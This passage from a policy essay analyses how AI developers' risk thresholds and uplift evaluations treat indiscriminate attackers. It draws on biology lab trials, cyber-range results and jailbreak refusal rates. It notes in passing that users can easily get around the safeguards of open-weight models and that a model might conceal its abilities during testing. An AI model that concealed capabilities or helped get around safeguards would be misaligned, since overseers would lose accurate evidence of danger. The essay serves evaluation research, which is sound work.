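California's lower figure, more than 50 deaths, could cover such an attack if a model ran the weapon without meaningful human oversight, because the same conduct by a person might be murder. It is less clear whether a weapon lacks oversight when somebody deliberately sent it to kill. The law also covers only the most advanced models, and an attacker may prefer a small one that runs on the drone itself.

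Companies can still forbid these uses in their ordinary rules for customers. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses concerns other than catastrophic risk in its usage policy. But developers can't use such rules to determine when a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the rules do little about models that people run on their own computers.

### The objection to "hardened"

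An attacker who will accept any victim can avoid well-protected ones. The attacker Amazon's researchers observed gave up on hardened targets and moved on to easier ones. If a model makes it much easier to break into poorly protected systems but still fails against hardened ones, it may be extremely useful to such an attacker without reaching the Critical threshold.

Imagine 10,000 organisations, of which 100 are hardened. One AI model can break into 30% of the ordinary organisations but none of the hardened ones. A better model can break into 30% of each group.

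| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that an indiscriminate attacker could break into | 2,970 | 3,000 |
| Chance of breaking into one chosen, hardened organisation | 0% | 30% |
| Total harm, if each hardened organisation matters 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one | 2,970 | 32,970 |

Probably only the better model would count as Critical, but it gives the indiscriminate attacker just 1% more victims. He may already have most of what he wants before a model reaches that level. The Critical level is much more useful for spotting when a particular hardened target becomes vulnerable.

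The bottom row is the best defence of OpenAI's wording. Hardened systems include some of the power companies, banks and military networks whose failure would hurt the most people. If these systems matter enough, the better model is far more dangerous to society, even though it adds few victims. An attacker who wants only to do as much damage as possible, no matter whom it hurts, would then choose hardened targets too, so a hardened target doesn't always imply a selective attacker.

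The criticism is also weaker for software that is both hardened and widely used. A browser may be very well protected and run on hundreds of millions of computers. Anyone who gets past its defences can reach a huge number of people at once, as in the earlier example where 500 targets share one defence. Astra's published results were against a browser and an operating system, so they could matter at least as much to an indiscriminate attacker as to a selective one. The criticism applies better to the second route to Critical, attacks on hardened targets, than to the first, flaws in many hardened systems.

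Some people doubted these levels before Astra. In the 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic said they were "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

The biological thresholds mostly avoid the problem because they describe the attacker's skill and the danger of the weapon, not how well the victims are protected. They also don't require the attacker to control who falls ill. The lower thresholds cover only people with some technical background or resources, which leaves out the least able, but this should make a developer act sooner. A model that could guide someone with no training could presumably also guide a science graduate, so it would reach the threshold for the graduate first.

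A cyber threshold based on hardened targets makes a developer act later than one based on weak targets, because a model will usually be able to break into weak systems first. A threshold meant to catch the first serious danger should therefore describe the easiest attack that could do serious harm. Whether that attack involves a hardened target depends on how much harm counts as serious.

The objection still partly applies to the biological thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold covers only weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, so help with a smaller attack on strangers wouldn't count. This is a limit on scale, not selectivity, and a company has to set a minimum scale somewhere.

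### Does the lower level solve the problem?

OpenAI can reply that its safeguards against misuse start at High, before a model reaches Critical. High covers models that help attackers work on a larger scale. OpenAI began treating models as High about seven months before it decided that Astra was Critical, so an indiscriminate attacker trying to use its models would have faced safeguards throughout that time.

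This shows that OpenAI has considered such attackers, but it is less convincing as a claim that the safeguards at High were strong enough. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model at High, refused 59%, so it complied almost five times as often. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not OpenAI's filters or its monitoring for suspicious accounts. Still, OpenAI clearly thought it needed to do more once a model reached Critical. If an indiscriminate attacker gets most of his advantage from a model at High, the stronger protections came after that advantage was already available.

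OpenAI's High threshold may also miss some of the help an indiscriminate attacker wants. A model might make existing attacks easier for beginners without automating a whole operation or finding new flaws. Under the threshold's wording, OpenAI could decide that this removes a bottleneck, because automation and finding flaws are only examples of how a model might do so, or that the model merely gives technical help with known methods.

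The reply doesn't work for companies that have no lower level. Google has only one cyber level, although its broad wording might cover a model that is useful mainly against weak systems. The reply also doesn't work for freely downloadable models, unless their developers adopt similar rules and find a way to enforce them after release.

A threshold based on weak targets could measure how many of them a person can attack with the model, and how cheaply. OpenAI's High threshold already moves in that direction because it includes scale. OpenAI might also object that a threshold would be useless if it only measured whether a model can help attack one weak target. Even quite old models could help someone break into a neglected computer, so almost every model would cross that threshold and need the strictest safeguards. Those safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI warns that its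 checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

### Were weak systems exposed anyway?

The other reply is that attackers broke into poorly protected computers on a large scale long before they had AI, as in the WannaCry attack of 2017. If anyone determined enough could already do this, a model that helps may add little risk, and developers would do better to worry about attacks on systems that used to be safe.

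An experienced criminal with good tools may get little uplift from a model against an easy target. OpenAI applies the same idea in its framework, where it closely tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning people couldn't have caused them with the tools available in about 2021.

But OpenAI also says that a familiar outcome counts as new if it happens on a larger scale, at a lower cost or through a different kind of attacker. AI could change all three. The organisations that Acronis's lone operator attacked with AI agents may all have been vulnerable already, but attacking so many would previously have taken a team.

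A system can also be vulnerable for years without anyone attacking it because, as Herley argued, most potential victims aren't worth an attacker's time. Suppose 9,900 organisations have weak defences, and a criminal has time to try 100 of them and succeeds 30% of the time. If AI lets him try 5,000 at the same success rate, the number of victims rises from 30 to 1,500, although no organisation's defences have changed. The reply assumes that the strength of the defences limited the number of victims, but the limit may have been the attacker's time.

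The reply is stronger if other attackers were already reaching most of the weak systems, because one more attacker with an AI model would then mainly compete with them for the same victims. That may be partly true of crime for profit, since Herley expected automated crime to push down the price of stolen goods. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to destroy data, because a thief who copies data usually leaves the original in place, where it can still be destroyed.

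Developers also have to decide whether to count other companies' models among the tools people already have. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. This makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equally good one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, each could correctly conclude that its own model adds almost no risk, while all of them together make it much easier to attack weak systems.

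## What the tests measure, and for which attacker

When developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, they decide who uses it, what those people attempt and what counts as success. Each decision can make the test more representative of one kind of attacker than another. None of the biological tests described below requires anyone to limit who would fall ill, so the results already apply to an attacker who doesn't care who is harmed. Many cyber tests give a model a single simulated network and record whether it takes full control, which is closer to what an attacker with a chosen target has to do.

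### Questions, tasks and people

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions, which developers can put to every new model. A high score means the model has knowledge that an expert could use, so it gives some idea of how much the model could help experts do harm. It is poor evidence of how much the model would help beginners, because they may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

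Other tests have the model do a task by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. If a model needs no human help, the floor and the ceiling may be close together, since a beginner who can type in a goal can do nearly everything the model can. But testers are often specialists who prepare tools and instructions for the model, and a beginner might not get the same results.

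Trials with people measure uplift directly.

| Kind of test | Who does the work | What it comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model | Knowledge an expert could use, which is part of the ceiling |
| Task without human help | The model, often with tools that specialists prepared | The ceiling, and also the floor if a beginner could set it up |
| Trial with beginners | People with little training, helped by the model | The floor |
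| Trial with specialists | Trained people, helped by the model | The ceiling |

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compare several of these measures in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In their study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments tried to solve difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models from 2025, and others had only the internet. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models as without them.

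On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and beginners with models 25%. Because beginners with models scored lower than the best model alone, a developer would have had to test both to learn what the model could do and what beginners could do with it. On one set of long tasks, for which the researchers had given everyone the most important published paper, the models made no measurable difference.

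### A trial in a real laboratory

Solving problems on a computer doesn't require manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

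The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their only training was in safety and, before they were split into groups, in how to use AI models. They attempted five tasks that together represented a longer virology project. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff assessing the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

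Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

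Other measures were more favourable to the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. On one task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, at 80% against 63%, but one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

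After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For all three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The models of mid-2025 gave these beginners a far smaller boost than in the earlier invented example, where tripling the chance for each of five skills made a group 243 times as likely to succeed.

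The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on its main measure, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't rule one out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. But so few people finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results still surprised people who follow the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers predictions from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Overall, they expected 12% of people to finish without models and 27% with them. According to one organiser's reflections on the trial, published by METR (2026), several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after the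 results.

### Later models and unusual users

This may be partly because participants used the models badly. For example, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help when an experiment goes wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the argument that people learn some practical skills better by watching than by reading.

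But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task, which began with choices that participants could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants who had models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that hands-on work was the main difficulty. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had gone on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

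The higher figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, because people who made the right choices were probably more capable in other ways too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the lab work anyway. They found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions, so they think a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but they are predicting what people will achieve from what a model can answer, and forecasters had recently overestimated how well beginners would do with models that scored well on written tests.

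The trial therefore can't provide an estimate for the models available in December 2026. It also doesn't show that the few people who finished could have made a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants also faced limits that a determined attacker might not. They had only eight weeks and couldn't ask other people for help or study outside the sessions.

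An average can also obscure the few people whose results matter most. Suppose a model enabled one beginner in 100 to finish the work and did nothing for the other 99. There would be a 46% chance that a group of 77 included nobody the model helped. Since a few people succeed without models, a trial would need tens of thousands of participants to detect the change reliably. Yet at the same rate, the model would help eight of the 800 people in the earlier example who were willing to cause indiscriminate harm.

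### Cyber tests and the targets they use

More recently, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they tested 157 people with different levels of skill, half of whom could use AI models. The participants attempted three complete simulated attacks, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without a model.

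On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but most of the estimates weren't statistically significant. Beginners gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as models helping people get started, through basic skills or motivation, more than helping them carry out the whole attack. Unlike in Hong and colleagues' trial, safeguards also interfered, and half of the people with models had at least one request refused.

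These participants did much of the work themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents that carry out attacks on their own, and reached the more worrying conclusion in its title. The two studies are compatible, because a beginner may gain little from a model's advice but a great deal from handing the whole job to an agent. A trial that measures only advice can therefore underestimate what a beginner can do with AI.

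The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do alone. Some of its tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the model has to recover hidden data. Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model tries to take over.

| Test in 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges | Separate security puzzles | Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% |
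| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the first two results, which date from the spring. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and in ranges of this type AISI gives the model a way in before it starts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the harder test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's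 hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Testers keep making the targets harder because strong models soon solve the easy ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the best models had begun to exceed the limits of AISI's methods even before Zero Energy. Harder targets are useful for finding the most a model can do and for learning whether an important, well-protected system is in danger. They are less informative about an attacker who avoids such systems, like the one Amazon described.

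#### How often a model has to succeed

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can do with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts take to do them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and models released afterwards did better than the trend. But high reliability matters much less to an attacker who would accept any of many victims than to one with a specific target.

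Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of taking over each of 1,000 ordinary networks, and the attempts are independent. If testers give it ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that all ten will fail. But an attacker who uses the model on all 1,000 networks has a 95% chance of taking over at least one. A score of zero in a small test is therefore much more reassuring about an attacker who needs one particular network than about an attacker who will accept any of them.

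This argument has limits. A thousand attempts cost a hundred times as much as ten, and they may all fail for the same reason. Taking over one ordinary network would also rarely count as severe harm. To judge how dangerous the attacker is, testers would need to know how many systems he could damage on a given budget and how much each loss would matter.

None of the cyber tests described here estimates the harm a model could do across many ordinary systems. The result on The Last Ones comes closest because the network was weak, but it covers only one network. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and even an exact rate would apply only to similar networks.

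Freely downloadable models make the missing estimate more important. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found these models trail the best closed ones on cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten. They also cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but an attacker looking for weak targets may not need a model that capable.

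### Can question sets still rule danger out?

In June 2025, before the laboratory trial, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Four of the companies had apparently published none. Multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets.

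Ho and Berg could learn little about the tests that companies had designed themselves. In one of Anthropic's trials, a fivefold improvement would have indicated significant additional risk. People using only the internet had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have meant scoring 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg pointed out that disclosing the range of possible scores probably wouldn't help an attacker, though companies have a good reason to withhold details that could. The tests also largely ignored physical obstacles.

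SecureBio, which writes some of these tests, defends them in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, ranking them above theoretical arguments but below trials with people. It says that a model that does badly even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance probably lacks the knowledge to be dangerous in that way. Testers can also repeat a question set for every new model, whereas a large trial takes so long that new models appear before it ends, as four did during Hong and colleagues' trial.

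This is a good defence of question sets for weak models, but a test can rule out danger only if the model fails it. METR argues that companies can no longer rely on question sets alone, because models now outperform experts on most of them. The difference in cost between question sets and trials may also be smaller than SecureBio suggests. SecureBio says a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good trial costs millions, but METR puts the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and one well-known question set at $2.9 million.

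Harder questions may restore some of the tests' value. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing tasks were no longer informative, but that some difficult ones still separated newer models from older ones. Recent progress was concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real danger. But a model's failure on a very hard test is less reassuring than failure on an easy one, because a model might not need the hardest knowledge to help an attacker.

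SecureBio accepts most of the criticisms. It notes that scores usually underestimate what a motivated user could get from a model, and that a model might conceal its abilities. It mainly proposes using trials with people to find out which questions predict success in the laboratory, then putting those questions to each new model. METR similarly suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable. Companies could keep releasing models between trials, but METR limits the idea to models whose safeguards a company can strengthen after release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

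### Beginners or experts first

Critics of the laboratory trial also argue that it tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot mistakes, so they should be able to use a model's dangerous abilities before beginners can. If companies add safeguards only after beginners succeed, they may be too late. The people in the best-known biological cases had relevant training.

The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber trained people. Suppose again that one person in 10 million, or about 800 people, is willing to cause mass death. If 4 million people have the relevant training and are no more or less willing than anyone else, the expected number of trained people among the 800 is only 0.4. A trained person would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to be equally dangerous. The table uses invented chances of success to show how a better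 model could change the balance.

| | Willing people | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with an early model | About 800 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 |
| Trained people with an early model | 0.4 | 1 in 20 | 0.02 |
| Beginners with a later model | About 800 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Trained people with a later model | 0.4 | 1 in 4 | 0.1 |

The greater danger comes from trained people with the early model and from beginners with the later one. On these numbers, the critics are right that a trial with experts would give an earlier warning, but that doesn't make experts the greater danger overall. If people with careers to lose are less willing to kill, as Amodei thinks, beginners could become the greater danger sooner.

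Experts may not always gain first. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, beginners seemed to gain more on the easiest attack, perhaps because people with technical skills could often manage it already. A model that makes easy attacks easier may help beginners most, and small-scale indiscriminate harm is more likely to follow this pattern. Causing a pandemic is more likely to depend on help with the hardest work, which may be useful only to specialists at first.

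Trials with experts are hard to run because experts vary more than beginners do, and two specialists may differ by 15 years of training. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the two results. Researchers could give half of the experts the model first, in case practice makes the second task easier. METR adds that success in original research is hard to define, and that such a study would need stricter oversight because some of the work could be dangerous.

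### Measuring people instead of answers

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) think safety research pays too much attention to what models write. A tester who gets a model to produce forbidden instructions usually stops there, without checking whether anyone could use them or could have found them elsewhere. They want developers to measure uplift instead.

They recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is

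U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

On several of Zhang and colleagues' tests, people with the model did better than people without it but worse than the model alone. When that happens, the users may be lowering the model's performance. If nobody can do the task without the model and some people can with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

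The ratio can mislead when the question is how many people could cause harm. A model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 has a ratio of five, and one that raises it from 20% to 40% has a ratio of two. Among 10,000 users, the first model enables four more people to succeed and the second enables 2,000 more. A regulator who looked only at the ratio would worry more about the first model, which would be a mistake unless its task was far more destructive.

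Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold increase. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' result is more reassuring than its low statistical power suggests, because even the top of its confidence interval is well below a fivefold increase. But the result applies only to the average beginner using a model from mid-2025, and a smaller increase could matter if enough people were willing to try.

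Few earlier studies come close to what they recommend. Several of the nine public evaluations they list don't give the number of participants, and the available ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. They also suggest using a statistical formula to predict a new model's uplift from its question scores, so that developers don't have to repeat a trial for every release. SecureBio's proposal is similar, but nine studies with different tasks and users are too few to make such a formula reliable.

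### Evidence about an indifferent attacker

To judge the danger from someone who doesn't care whom he hurts, testers need to know how much results vary between users, as well as the average. If 99 people gain nothing and one gains a great deal, that one may be the person to worry about. Trials should include people with some training and strong motivation as well as beginners, and researchers should publish the spread of results for each group. They could also study the few who do best and repeat the test with more people like them, since one success could easily be luck.

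Tests should also measure outcomes that matter to an indiscriminate attacker. In cybersecurity, that means estimating what share of ordinary systems a model can compromise, at what cost and with how much damage, rather than how reliably it can compromise one difficult network. The sample must be varied because a hundred copies of the same system amount to one test. Testers can do this entirely on simulated systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders as well, and for ordinary organisations those defenders should be no better than the ones such organisations have.

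Nobody can ethically measure the outcome of a biological attack, so researchers have to test safe tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether success at one safe task predicts success at similar safe tasks before drawing conclusions about a dangerous one. That would improve the evidence, but the inference from safe tasks to a real weapon would still rest on judgement.

Records of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tasks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious cyber activity. It would be more useful here if it also recorded how attackers chose their victims, how many they reached and whether they could have done the same without AI. The public tracker described earlier counts incidents by how much the AI did, so a change towards less selective attacks could go unnoticed.

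Cyberattacks are common enough for investigators to learn from them and for companies to adjust their safeguards. Waiting to learn from incidents would be reckless with biological weapons, because the first clear incident might be a catastrophe. SecureBio points out that even then it could be hard to prove that AI made the difference, especially if the attacker already had most of the necessary skills. It concludes that people making decisions about AI and biology will have to accept more uncertainty than regulators do when they approve a drug, because wrongly declaring a model safe could do far more harm.
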